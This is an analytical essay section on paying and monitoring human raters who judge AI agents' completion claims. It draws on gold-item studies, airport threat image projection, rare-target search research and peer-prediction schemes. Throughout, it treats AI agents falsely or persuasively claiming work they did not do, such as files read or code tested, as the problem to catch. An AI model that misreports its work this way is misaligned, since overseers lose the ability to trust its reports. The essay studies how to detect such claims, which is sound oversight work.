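Liu, Cai and colleagues set two criteria for gold items. Each should have a clearly correct answer, because if thoughtful people split evenly on a question, the company can't distinguish a thoughtful choice from a random one. Gold items should also have the same format as ordinary work and come from the same distribution. Otherwise annotators may learn to recognise them, in which case scores on gold items won't measure the quality of the annotators' other work.

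To find such items cheaply, the team uses a reward model. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted chance, *p̂*, that people will prefer the first answer:

*p̂* = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

An item's certainty is 2 × |*p̂* − ½|, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the first answer scores 2 points higher, *p̂* is 0.88 and the certainty is 0.76. A lead of 0.2 points gives a certainty of 0.10. The company takes the items with the highest certainty and, ideally, has experts remove any that are still doubtful.

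To check the method, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared one reward model's predictions with the recorded preferences in six datasets. In most of the datasets, more than 90% of the predictions for the most certain tenth of items matched the recorded preferences. The pattern was similar for two other reward models.

This method fits the first criterion better than the second. The most certain items are usually pairs in which one answer is obviously better, so they aren't a representative sample of ordinary work. If annotators notice that these pairs decide the bonus, they can look for them and skim everything else. Even if they don't notice, they may still pass by skimming, because these pairs are easy.

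For completion claims, the method could exclude the cases that an employer most needs to test. A reward model learns from people's verdicts, so it is likely to give high scores to false claims that regularly fool people. If it scores a persuasive false report and an honest one about equally, the selection rule discards the pair. Worse, if it scores the false report much higher, the pair would enter the gold set with the wrong answer, and a rater who caught the false claim would lose the bonus.

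Liu, Wang and colleagues address the related problem that reward models are often overconfident. For two of their datasets, they sort predictions into 30 groups and replace each prediction with the share of people in its group who preferred that answer. This makes the probabilities match human verdicts more closely, but it can't correct an error that the people and the model share.

The first criterion is still sound for completion claims if the certainty comes from the transcript. In preference labelling, an item is certain when nearly everyone would agree on it, but a transcript can prove a completion claim false even if most raters would approve it. An employer can therefore use persuasive false claims as gold items if someone has independently established the answer.

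Hard gold items measure effort less precisely than easy ones. Suppose careful raters get 95% of the easy gold reports right but only 75% of the hard ones, and careless raters get half of either kind right. Under the formulas in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a linear contract would need seven or eight times as many hard items as easy ones to achieve the same shortfall for someone who is careful 90% of the time. The bonus would depend largely on luck if there were too few hard items, but using only easy items would reward a kind of care that misses the persuasive claims.

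### Ninety annotators on Prolific

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their gold items on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding online study participants. Each person saw nine pairs of AI answers to awkward requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold. Everyone received base pay, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both gold items right. The job description warned them that the attention check would look similar to the other questions.

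For 45 people, the gold items were the two ordinary pairs that the reward model had scored with the most certainty. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence saying that the question was an attention check and which response to select. The researchers chose the required response at random, and in one of the printed examples it was the harmful one. An annotator who compared those two answers carefully but overlooked the added sentence would have failed the check.

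The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs between people who passed both gold items and people who failed at least one.

| Type of gold item | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed answer | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Realistic gold separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. With seven scored pairs, each answer counts for about 14 points, so the gap between careful and careless annotators was roughly three-quarters of an answer with realistic gold and half an answer with the other gold. That difference could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

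Two gold items are also far fewer than the team recommends, and paying or dismissing people based on them would lead to many mistakes. Someone choosing at random on the realistic items would pass both a quarter of the time, while someone who is right 92% of the time would fail at least one about 15% of the time.

Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that realistic gold items influence annotators' behaviour more strongly. Their experiment can't show that, because all 90 people could earn the bonus, so there was no comparison group. People who were already careful would tend to do well on both the gold items and the other seven pairs, even if the bonus had no effect. The experiment does show that gold items can help identify careful annotators.

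To test the bonus, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign some people to label the same pairs for a flat fee. A second flat-fee group, paid as much in total as the bonus group, would have shown whether any improvement came from the condition attached to the bonus or from higher pay. The distinction matters because an unconditional dollar worked as well as a conditional one in the typo experiment. The researchers do, however, cite a 2011 study by Harris in which positive incentives based on gold items improved workers' accuracy.

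The seven scored pairs were also easy. The researchers kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 90%, so they could treat that preference as correct. That was sensible for measuring carelessness, but the accuracy figures don't show how well the people who passed would have judged an answer written to mislead them.

### Checking annotators against themselves

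Liu, Wang and colleagues also propose self-consistency monitoring, which needs no gold items. The company slips some items into the work twice and counts how often the annotator gives the same verdict both times. The researchers wanted an alternative to expert review, which works poorly when reasonable people disagree. On three of their four datasets, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 items per annotator to reliably distinguish someone who was always careful from someone who was careful 80 or 90% of the time. They point out that a company that could pay for that much expert time could have the experts label the data themselves.

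In their model, an annotator who chooses at random agrees with their earlier verdict half the time. A careful annotator agrees with probability 1 − *δ*/2, where *δ* allows for occasional changes of mind. For someone who is careful on a share *η* of items, the chance of agreement is

½ + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2

With *δ* at 0.02, an annotator who is always careful agrees with themselves 99% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items agrees about 89% of the time. The company can base either a threshold bonus or linear pay on the result. In the team's calculations, this check outperforms expert review most clearly on the dataset with the most ambiguous pairs. However, they simulated the annotators' consistency rather than asking real annotators to label anything twice.

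The method works only if careless raters answer at random. When raters judge completion claims, the obvious way to save effort is to approve every report. A rater who did that would score 100% for consistency, slightly higher than a careful rater who sometimes changes their mind, and would earn the bonus without opening any transcripts.

Self-consistency also can't expose a rater who tries hard but is fooled in the same way each time. If a confident summary convinces a rater that an agent read all 240 files, the same summary will probably convince them again a week later. A rater who approved the report the first time but found the unread files the second time would count as inconsistent, even though the second verdict was right. Raters may also remember a report that took half an hour to read and repeat their earlier verdict.

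Repeating an item is more informative if the employer edits it so that the correct verdict changes. A rater might see an honest report that admits to unread files and, days later, a version edited to claim that the agent read everything. Giving both the same verdict would be a mistake. But the employer has to know which version is false, so the second report is another gold item.

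## Airport baggage screening: planted threats and rare targets

Airports already mix planted items into real work on a very large scale. Many use threat image projection (TIP), which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener, the security officer at the monitor, has to notice the weapon and call for a search. The system then reveals that the weapon was a test image. TIP is therefore a form of visible gold, used in a job where real targets are extremely rare.

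At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum TIP hit rate to take remedial training, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). They must pass an image-reading test before they return to work. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sets a monthly target and also retrains screeners who miss it, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Because scores lead to retraining rather than bonuses, TIP offers evidence about planted items and feedback, but not about pay.

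### How rarity affects searchers

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in simulated baggage images, with a tool in 50%, 10% or 1% of the images. The share of tools they missed was about four times as high at 1% as at 50%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments with many kinds of images, making targets rare raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30 or 40%.

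The rarity of targets also affects professionals. WBUR (2011) describes a study in which researchers slipped test cases into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and also had radiologists read 100 cases in one sitting, half of which showed cancer. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* summarises a similar study, in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of images. Threats were common only in the fourth set. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

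Two other studies used a phone game and simulated surveillance footage. The game, Airport Scanner, has 78 kinds of banned item, 30 of which almost never appear, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the video experiment, described by Carnegie Mellon University, people watched the footage for two hours.

| Searchers | When targets were common | When targets were rare | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
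|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Cancer in half of cases | Ordinary screening work | 12% | 30% |
| Airport Scanner players | Item appears more than 1% of the time | Item appears less than 0.15% of the time | 8% | 73% |
| Video watchers | 25 threats in two hours | 2 threats in two hours | 25% | 45% |

The radiologists' figures come from deliberately difficult cases, so 30% is not their normal miss rate. Reading 100 cases in one sitting differs from clinical work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

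Half of the bags in the game contained a target (Medical Xpress, 2013), so players often found targets, but they still missed most of the very rare kinds. Raters who often flag miscounts and other minor errors could likewise stay alert in general but overlook a rare, dangerous claim.

### A higher threshold and a shorter search

People who expect few targets demand stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner when they haven't found any. A rater who expects few false claims might therefore notice a suspicious line in a transcript and dismiss it, or stop reading before reaching it.

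Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's decision threshold shifted towards answering "no target" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not change significantly. Professionals and novices showed similar shifts.

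Some of the evidence for early stopping comes from eye tracking, which shows that people inspect fewer objects when targets are rare (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). People also miss some targets because they get used to pressing the "no target" key and press it too quickly. In an experiment by Fleck and Mitroff, letting people correct their last answer reduced the effect. Raters who spend half an hour on a report probably make few errors of that kind.

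Feedback can make the problem worse. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the threshold shifted more when people learned the right answer after every image. They attribute this to the feedback repeatedly confirming that targets are rare. If an employer knew the truth about every report and shared it with raters, it would mostly be telling them that they were right to approve. Giving feedback only on gold items avoids this if the gold set contains plenty of false claims.

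### The best threshold for flagging a report

A higher threshold can be reasonable when false claims are rare, because a suspicious passage is then more likely to have an innocent explanation. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, gives the threshold that earns a rater the most on average.

Let *L* be how many times more likely the evidence in a transcript would be if the claim were false than if it were true. Let *p* be the base rate of false claims, and let *V* be the value to the rater of each outcome. The rater should flag the report when *L* is greater than

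*β* = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*V*(correct acceptance) − *V*(false alarm)] / [*V*(hit) − *V*(miss)]

The formula comes from comparing flagging a claim with accepting it. Given the evidence, the odds that the claim is false are *L* × *p* / (1 − *p*). Flagging a false claim gains the difference in value between a hit and a miss, while flagging a true one loses the difference in value between a correct acceptance and a false alarm. Flagging is the better choice when the odds multiplied by the possible gain exceed the possible loss, which rearranges to *L* > *β*.

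Suppose one report in ten is false, and a rater earns $0.10 for each correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. The rater earns the most on average by flagging a report only when the evidence is more than 9 times (9 × 0.10 / 0.10) as likely under a false claim as under a true one. If it is only eight times as likely, the rater should still approve the report. To lower the threshold to 1, so that the rater flags any report where the evidence favours a false claim, the pay for correctly flagging a false report must rise to $0.90.

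The next table shows the effect on 100 reports, 10 of them false. The rater distinguishes true claims from false ones as well as the careful rater in the first section, who caught 70% of false claims and flagged 10% of true ones. The calculation assumes that the strength of the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for true claims and one for false.

| Pay for a hit | Best threshold | False claims caught, of 10 | True claims flagged, of 90 |
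|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| $0.30 | 3 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| $0.90 | 1 | 8.2 | 16.5 |

The higher payment makes the rater more willing to flag reports but no better at judging them. It more than doubles the number of false claims caught and multiplies false alarms by eleven. At $0.90, two-thirds of the flags are wrong.

If the verdicts feed into training, those false alarms push agents to hedge about finished work. An agent that finishes its work and plainly says so would be approved 98% of the time at the $0.10 rate, but only 82% at $0.90. However, the higher rate would cut approval of false claims from 62% to 18%.

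An employer could keep much of that benefit by having someone re-check flagged reports before using the verdicts in training. Airports routinely do a similar check when they open a suspicious bag. But a bag search usually takes minutes, while re-checking the 25 or so flagged reports in the last row, at 25 minutes each, would take about ten hours.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the payments, but the incentive to read depends on their size. With $0.90 for a hit and $0.10 for a correct acceptance, a rater averages 9 cents per report by either approving everything or flagging everything. Reading carefully earns about 15 cents per report. If careful reading takes $10 of the rater's time per report, the employer would have to pay roughly $17.50 for each correct acceptance and $158 for each hit to make it worthwhile.

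If the employer pays only for verdicts on gold items, the relevant *p* is the share of false claims among those items. If half the gold reports are false, equal pay for hits and correct acceptances is enough to bring the threshold to 1. But raters who can't tell which reports are gold will use the same threshold on ordinary ones and raise false alarms at the same high rate.

### Experiments that paid more for rare targets

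In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) tested whether people respond to payments as this theory predicts. Participants looked for a familiar object in a cluttered scene, while the researchers varied how often it appeared and how many points each outcome was worth. In the "Airport" scheme, participants lost more points for a miss than for a false alarm, and earned more for a hit than for correctly reporting no target.

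People missed rare targets more often, as in other studies, but higher rewards for finding them restored the detection rate. A model that maximizes expected reward accurately predicted detection in every condition, and people learned the best strategy quickly. If the higher rewards worked by lowering people's threshold for reporting a target, they should also have increased false alarms, as in the table above.

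Other researchers have found weaker effects. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, cite two studies that contradict Navalpakkam and colleagues' result, and also ran their own experiments with 36 people each. Participants had to remember three possible targets, and half of the displays contained one of these targets. The most common target made up 70% of the targets shown and the rarest 10%.

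In one experiment, people earned 7 points for finding the rarest target and 1 point for finding the most common, which made the expected rewards equal given how often each appeared. In another, every target earned 2 points. People found the rarest target faster and missed it less often when it was worth 7 points, but they still did worse on it than on the most common one. Evidently, expected reward doesn't fully explain the effect of frequency.

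Points only earned entries in a £25 lottery, and larger payments might have closed the gap. The comparison between the two experiments was also exploratory. Hadjipanayi and colleagues doubt that airports could afford to reward screeners this way at work, and suggest using such rewards in training instead.

### Do planted threats help people find real ones?

Laboratory experiments suggest that planting targets helps people find real ones, but mainly those of the same kind. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, raised the share of Ts found in the ordinary displays. The students also searched slightly longer before answering that there was no T (3.0 seconds instead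 of 2.8).

In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os, and the reverse happened when every planted target was an O. When a letter made up just a fifth of the planted targets, students got slightly better at finding it.

Eye tracking in a third experiment helps explain why. Planting targets raised the overall hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. Students looked at about as many letters before giving up as they did without planted targets, but they looked earlier at letters that resembled the target planted most often. A final experiment suggested that planting targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone didn't explain the gain.

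False alarms stayed around 2% or lower in the first two experiments, but the target was a T, which is easy to recognise once someone looks straight at it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study by Wolfe and colleagues in which inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback was the only one of seven remedies that improved detection. It also increased false alarms. Completion claims are often ambiguous, so planting false ones will probably increase false alarms too.

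The University of Illinois News Bureau describes an experiment in which 16 volunteers got better at spotting knives in X-rayed luggage with practice, but the improvement did not carry over when the researchers changed the size of the knives. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra known cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen the images.

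No published study appears to compare how many real or smuggled test weapons airport screeners find with and without TIP, and in 2026 Becker and colleagues still described a direct benefit as only a possibility. Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average TIP hit rate of 88% at one European airport. By contrast, Police Magazine reported in October 2007 that screeners had missed fake bombs in 75% of 70 covert tests at Los Angeles and about 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare.

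Those results show why a high score on planted items is weak evidence of success against real threats. They don't show that TIP failed, because they come from different countries and years, and the smuggled bomb parts may have been much harder to recognise than the projected weapons. Researchers also cite a 95% miss rate for baggage screeners. That figure appears to come from government tests in 2015, but according to GAO the testers hid the items on their bodies rather than in bags, so TIP could hardly have helped screeners find them.

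TSA was poorly equipped to answer this question. GAO found that some airports had failed to report TIP scores in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software, and that TSA had never done a nationwide analysis of the scores it did have. TSA had also concluded that the results of one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable and probably overstated screeners' performance. An employer who wants to know whether gold items improve ordinary ratings would need to plan a comparison from the start.

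TIP scores can also mislead because some projected weapons look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. Some weapons cut through other objects or floated at odd angles. Others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

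Of the images of loose items in a tray, 65% had a flaw or an implausible scene, compared with 8% of the images of bags. Among the bag images, cluttered ones that hid the weapon better also tended to look more realistic. Screeners may therefore earn part of their score by spotting bad editing in easy images. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that this would become a security problem if screeners started searching for editing flaws instead of weapons.

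A gold report can be implausible in the same way. For example, the planted claim might be that an agent checked 240 files when it ran only two commands. That claim is more realistic after a long transcript in which the agent opened most of the files.

### Planting the rare, severe claims

In public coding sessions, overselling of some kind is common, but Transluce judged it severe in only 1.8%. Raters already see minor overclaims often, so planted items are most useful for the severe kind, such as a false claim that the agent tested code before deploying it.

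A rater who has the same ability as before, flags only severe claims and tries to get as many verdicts right as possible should use a threshold of about 55 when the base rate is 1.8%. If the employer adds reports containing severe false claims until the added reports make up one in ten, the overall base rate rises to 11.6% and the best threshold falls to about 7.6. The table shows how this would change the rater's verdicts on 1,000 ordinary reports, 18 of which contain a severe false claim.

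| | Severe claims caught, of 18 | Other reports wrongly flagged, of 982 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted claims | 2 | 1 |
| One planted claim in ten reports | 7 | 21 |

Real raters won't adjust this precisely, but the experiments found shifts in the same direction. The employer catches five additional severe claims and gets twenty additional false alarms, which is probably worthwhile if someone re-checks the flags. The planted claims also need to include every type of severe claim the employer cares about, because the students in Becker and colleagues' experiment improved only on letters that appeared among the planted targets.

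The biggest difference between screening baggage and reviewing transcripts is how long each item takes. *Checkpoint Security Screening Trade-Offs* (2015) gives a rate of 140 to 150 passengers per hour for a checkpoint lane, or about one every 25 seconds. A rater may need 25 minutes for one report, sixty times as long. Raters would therefore see planted claims much less often than screeners see planted weapons, and their sense that targets are common might fade long before they saw the next one.

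Stopping early could also do more damage with a transcript than with an image. A screener sees the whole image at once and may notice a gun without searching every corner, but a rater who stops a third of the way through a transcript cannot notice a failed test near the end. In laboratory searches, rarity mostly changed people's threshold for reporting a target, and their ability to recognise one stayed intact. With long transcripts, rarity might also make raters worse at telling true claims from false ones, because they would have read less of the evidence. Higher pay for hits would then lead raters to flag more claims by guesswork, unless it also persuaded them to keep reading.

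Starting each shift with short extracts, each containing a claim and the few passages needed to check it, would make planted claims more frequent. A rater could judge a dozen in the time one full report takes. The airport screeners' improvement carried over from a set with many threats to the next set with few, but both sets contained the same kind of image. Extracts would remind raters what a severe false claim looks like, but wouldn't give them practice finding the evidence in a long transcript.

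## Paying raters for agreeing with one another

Planted claims work only because the employer knows which reports contain them. Peer prediction instead compares raters with one another. Its simplest version pays two raters whenever they agree on a report.

Suppose 30% of reports contain a false claim, and two raters read every transcript and each reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they get paid for 68% of reports. They would get paid for 100% if they both approved everything without reading it.

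The simple rule can also discourage a rater from flagging a false claim after finding it, even if everyone else is careful. Kamble, Shah and colleagues (2015) explain in *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks* that payment for matching tempts people to give the answer they expect to be popular. Suppose one report in five is false, and a rater catches 70% of false claims and flags 10% of true ones. When this rater finds grounds to flag a report, the claim has a 64% chance of being false. But an equally careful colleague, who may miss the evidence, has only a 48% chance of flagging the same report, so the rater is more likely to be paid for approving it.

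Kamble and colleagues propose paying raters more when they agree on the rarer answer. In this example, raters flag 22% of reports, so the employer might pay $7.80 when two flags match and $2.20 when two approvals match. Before opening the transcript, a rater can expect about $1.72 from either verdict. After finding grounds to flag, the rater can expect $3.76 from flagging and $1.14 from approving.

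### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve the problem of blanket approval in a different way. They pay two raters for agreeing on a shared report, minus the agreement to be expected from their verdicts on unrelated reports:

score = *A* − *B*

*A* is 1 if the raters agree on the shared report and 0 if they don't. To calculate *B*, the employer looks at other reports that only one of the two raters judged. If the first rater flagged a share *u* of theirs and the second a share *v*, then

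*B* = *uv* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*)

The employer then multiplies the score by a dollar amount. A simpler version uses one other report from each rater. The raters gain a point if they agree on the shared report and lose a point if their verdicts on the two unrelated reports match.

The two raters who check everything each flag 38% of reports (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). *B* is therefore 0.38² + 0.62², or about 0.53, and their expected score is 0.68 − 0.53 = 0.15. Two raters who approve everything agree on unrelated reports as often as on shared ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. A rater who tosses a coin also earns 0 on average, as does one who approves everything while the other rater checks.

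More generally, if *b* is again the base rate and *h* and *f* are each rater's hit and false-alarm rates, raters who make their mistakes independently can expect a score of

2*b*(1 − *b*)(*h*₁ − *f*₁)(*h*₂ − *f*₂)

A rater can raise the score by telling true claims from false ones more accurately, but only if the other rater's verdicts also reflect the truth.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that their rule rewards effort under several assumptions. The true answer to every item is one of two options. Raters who make an effort are right more than half the time, and those who make none do no better than a coin toss. Raters don't know whose verdicts the employer will compare with theirs, and they can't tell items apart before examining them.

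Under these conditions, each rater does best by checking and reporting honestly if everyone else does, provided the pay covers the effort. Economists call this an equilibrium. No other equilibrium pays raters more, but one pays the same. In it, everyone checks carefully and then reports the opposite of what they found, which Dasgupta and Ghosh consider unlikely in practice. Everyone approving everything is also an equilibrium, but it pays nothing, and it stops being one if raters have some chance of being compared with a trusted colleague who always checks.

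The rule becomes expensive when false claims are rare. If reading a transcript takes $10 worth of a rater's time, each point must be worth more than $66 at a base rate of 30% and about $790 at 1.8%. The average payment is still about $10 per report, but a rater could gain or lose the full value of a point on any report. Under the simpler version, 100 reports would pay about $1,000 on average at either base rate, but luck would typically move that total by roughly $450 at 30% and by more than $5,000 at 1.8%. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score so that nobody owes money, but that would cost the employer another $66 or $790 per report.

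### Why a shared first impression beats checking

Raters who make no effort can still see how a report sounds. Suppose 60% of reports sound confident and 40% sound unsure, and the tone has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. Two raters who flag only the unsure-sounding reports agree on every shared report. On unrelated reports they agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so they score 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, more than three times the score of the pair who read the transcripts.

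| What both raters do | Agreement on the same report | Agreement on unrelated reports | Expected score | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Check, and are right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 80% |
| Flag only the one report in ten that is blatantly false | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 33% |
| Check, and are never wrong | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 100% |
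| Flag reports that sound unsure | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 40% |

Even raters who never made a mistake would earn less than the pair who went by tone. The rule pays most for verdicts that two people share exactly and that divide the reports about evenly, so raters who flagged every report of above-average length would score about 0.50. Raters who judge a long transcript carefully tend to match less exactly and divide the reports less evenly. Going by tone can pay more even when the tone isn't obvious. If each rater hears 60% of reports as confident, they need to agree about the tone only two-thirds of the time to earn more than the pair who check with 80% accuracy.

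Once other raters judge claims by tone, no single rater gains by going back to checking. A lone rater who checks scores 0 on average if tone is unrelated to truth, and less if false claims tend to sound confident. For example, if 80% of false claims and 51% of true ones sound confident, a rater who checks with 80% accuracy would score about −0.07 and would lose money for catching false claims that the others approve.

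Persuasive reports therefore give raters an easily shared signal that points towards approval. Some persuasive outputs can also mislead raters who do part of the work. The faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' study usually passed the simple tests people thought to run. Two raters who ran such tests independently would have agreed that the program worked, and the rule would have counted their agreement as evidence of effort.

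Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that the problem extends beyond one formula. No rule that compares only raters' answers, without prior knowledge of how careful answers would be distributed, can guarantee that checking pays best. They consider students grading one another's essays, who can see the length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. Suppose grades based on one of these features have the same statistical pattern as careful grades, with the same mix of answers and the same rate of agreement. A rule based only on the answers must pay the same for both, even though grading by that feature takes less work.

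The proof shows that such situations exist, not that they always arise. Raters who never discuss their work might not settle on the same signal, or might not trust others to use it. But *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), which extends the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule beyond yes-or-no answers, acknowledges that coordinating on an unintended signal may pay better than honesty.

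Honest raters can also face the wrong incentives because evidence comes in degrees. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that rules that reward honesty when people see one of two clear signals generally stop doing so when the signal can fall anywhere on a scale. A rater with mildly suspicious evidence might then earn more by flagging at a higher or lower threshold than the employer asked for.

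### Discounting a signal the employer can see

If the employer knows which low-effort signal raters might use, it can compare only reports that share that signal. When two raters have judged the same confident-sounding report, the employer subtracts their expected agreement on unrelated reports that also sound confident, rather than on all unrelated reports. Raters who go by tone then agree as often on the shared report as on the unrelated ones, so they score 0. The pair who check still score 0.15 if tone is unrelated to truth.

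In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to handle workers who copy their answers from a language model. The employer asks a model to label the same items, then gives credit only for agreement that the model's labels don't explain. They tested the method on real labels from crowd workers, after replacing some of the workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or mostly gave the most common label.

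On a set of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, the new score ranked a real worker above a cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for an earlier method that didn't use the model's labels. On three sets of labels for abusive comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

The method works best if the employer uses the same model as the cheaters. Even then, two sets of labels from one model resembled each other in ways that a third set didn't fully explain. The method can therefore catch workers who copy some answers outright, but it can't reliably catch those who check an item and then blend their own verdict with the model's. An employer would also have to think of every signal that takes little effort to spot, including length, formatting and lists of checkmarks.

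Zhang and colleagues assume that careful people judge better than the model, an assumption that may not hold for completion claims. The guided detector that Yang and colleagues tested caught most unfaithful claims and raised few false alarms. A rater who copied the verdicts of a detector that good could give the employer better verdicts than one who read the transcript.

### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

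The Bayesian truth serum uses people's predictions of one another's answers to reward the answers that turn out to be more common than people collectively predicted. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed it for questions whose true answers nobody can check, such as those about opinions. The score for an answer is

log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together and takes a root. People earn a separate score for predicting accurately. Under Prelec's assumptions, honest answers maximize a person's expected score even if they expect to be in the minority.

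This could help a minority of raters who find a false claim. Suppose ten raters judge a report. Seven see nothing wrong and predict that 5% of raters will flag it. The other three find the false claim, realise that it is easy to miss, and predict 30%.

| Verdict | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 30% | 8.6% | +1.25 |
| Approve | 70% | 86.7% | −0.21 |

The minority does well because the three raters who found the false claim can see why colleagues would approve the report, while the other seven see no reason for anyone to flag it. If everyone expected about 40% of raters to flag the report, perhaps because some colleagues flag nearly everything, the three flags would be less common than predicted and would score badly. Three raters who wrongly flagged a true claim could also score well if nobody else saw what had misled them. If all ten raters miss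 the false claim, there is no minority to reward.

The original method needs many people to answer each question. Even ten raters at 25 minutes each would spend more than four hours on one report. Kamble and colleagues add that predicting takes extra work, and that the theory relies on people calculating their predictions more precisely than crowd workers are likely to.

Experiments have mostly tested the serum on surveys. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items didn't exist. The serum heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people according to their scores made their answers more truthful. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, also found that the serum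 improved honesty in large surveys where they knew what distribution of answers to expect if people were honest.

Survey respondents already know whether they recognise a brand, so they only need a reason to be honest. Raters also need a reason to spend half an hour reading. In the 2011 pay experiment on Mechanical Turk, the instructions for the Bayesian truth serum may have helped only by making workers think again about their answers.

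An employer could collect predictions without basing pay on them. Raters would then have little reason to give false predictions, but also little reason to think hard about them. Prelec and two co-authors later used predictions to choose the answer most likely to be right, which Scientific American's *Hive Mind* calls the "surprisingly popular" one. In the example with ten raters, a majority vote would approve the report, but the surprisingly popular verdict would be that the claim is false. Prelec told the magazine that confidence ratings don't solve the same problem, because they don't show whether someone thinks they have information that others lack.

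### What paid players did in "Trick or Treat"

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested in *Trick or Treat* whether people paid by peer prediction would answer honestly. They turned the problem into an online Halloween game that 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers played.

In each round, a group of players visited one of two kinds of house with equal probability. One kind gave out M&M's 20% of the time, and the other 70% of the time. Otherwise, both gave out gummy bears. Each player secretly received one candy and told a clown which candy it was. The clown couldn't check, so it paid each player by comparing their claim with the other players' claims. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They saw a summary of one another's past claims but couldn't otherwise communicate. Everyone earned $1 plus their average reward per round, and that average could range from 10 cents to $1.50.

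The researchers tried four payment rules from a family developed by Jurca and Faltings. Under each rule, players who expected everyone else to be honest did best by being honest too. But the first two rules paid more if everyone always gave the same answer. Under the third, one player could gain by departing from a unanimous group, and the fourth paid unanimous groups very little.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that settled on a fixed pattern | Games that settled on honesty |
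|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, M&M's most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% (all M&M's) | 5% or fewer |
| Matching pays equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (all gummy bears) | Under 4% |
| One player gains by breaking unanimity | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% (three alike, one different) | None |
| Unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% (all M&M's) | None |

Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents per round. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with about 15% of players under the first rule, 20% under the third and 16% under the fourth. Peer prediction had given people a reason to look for a strategy that paid more than telling the truth. Even under the fourth rule, players averaged 57 cents a round, more than the 50 cents they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

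Players settled on gummy bears under the second rule even though both answers paid the same. Gummy bears were slightly more common (55% of candies), and some players said afterwards that this was why they chose them. Approval would be an even more obvious choice for raters, since most completion claims are true and approving takes no work.

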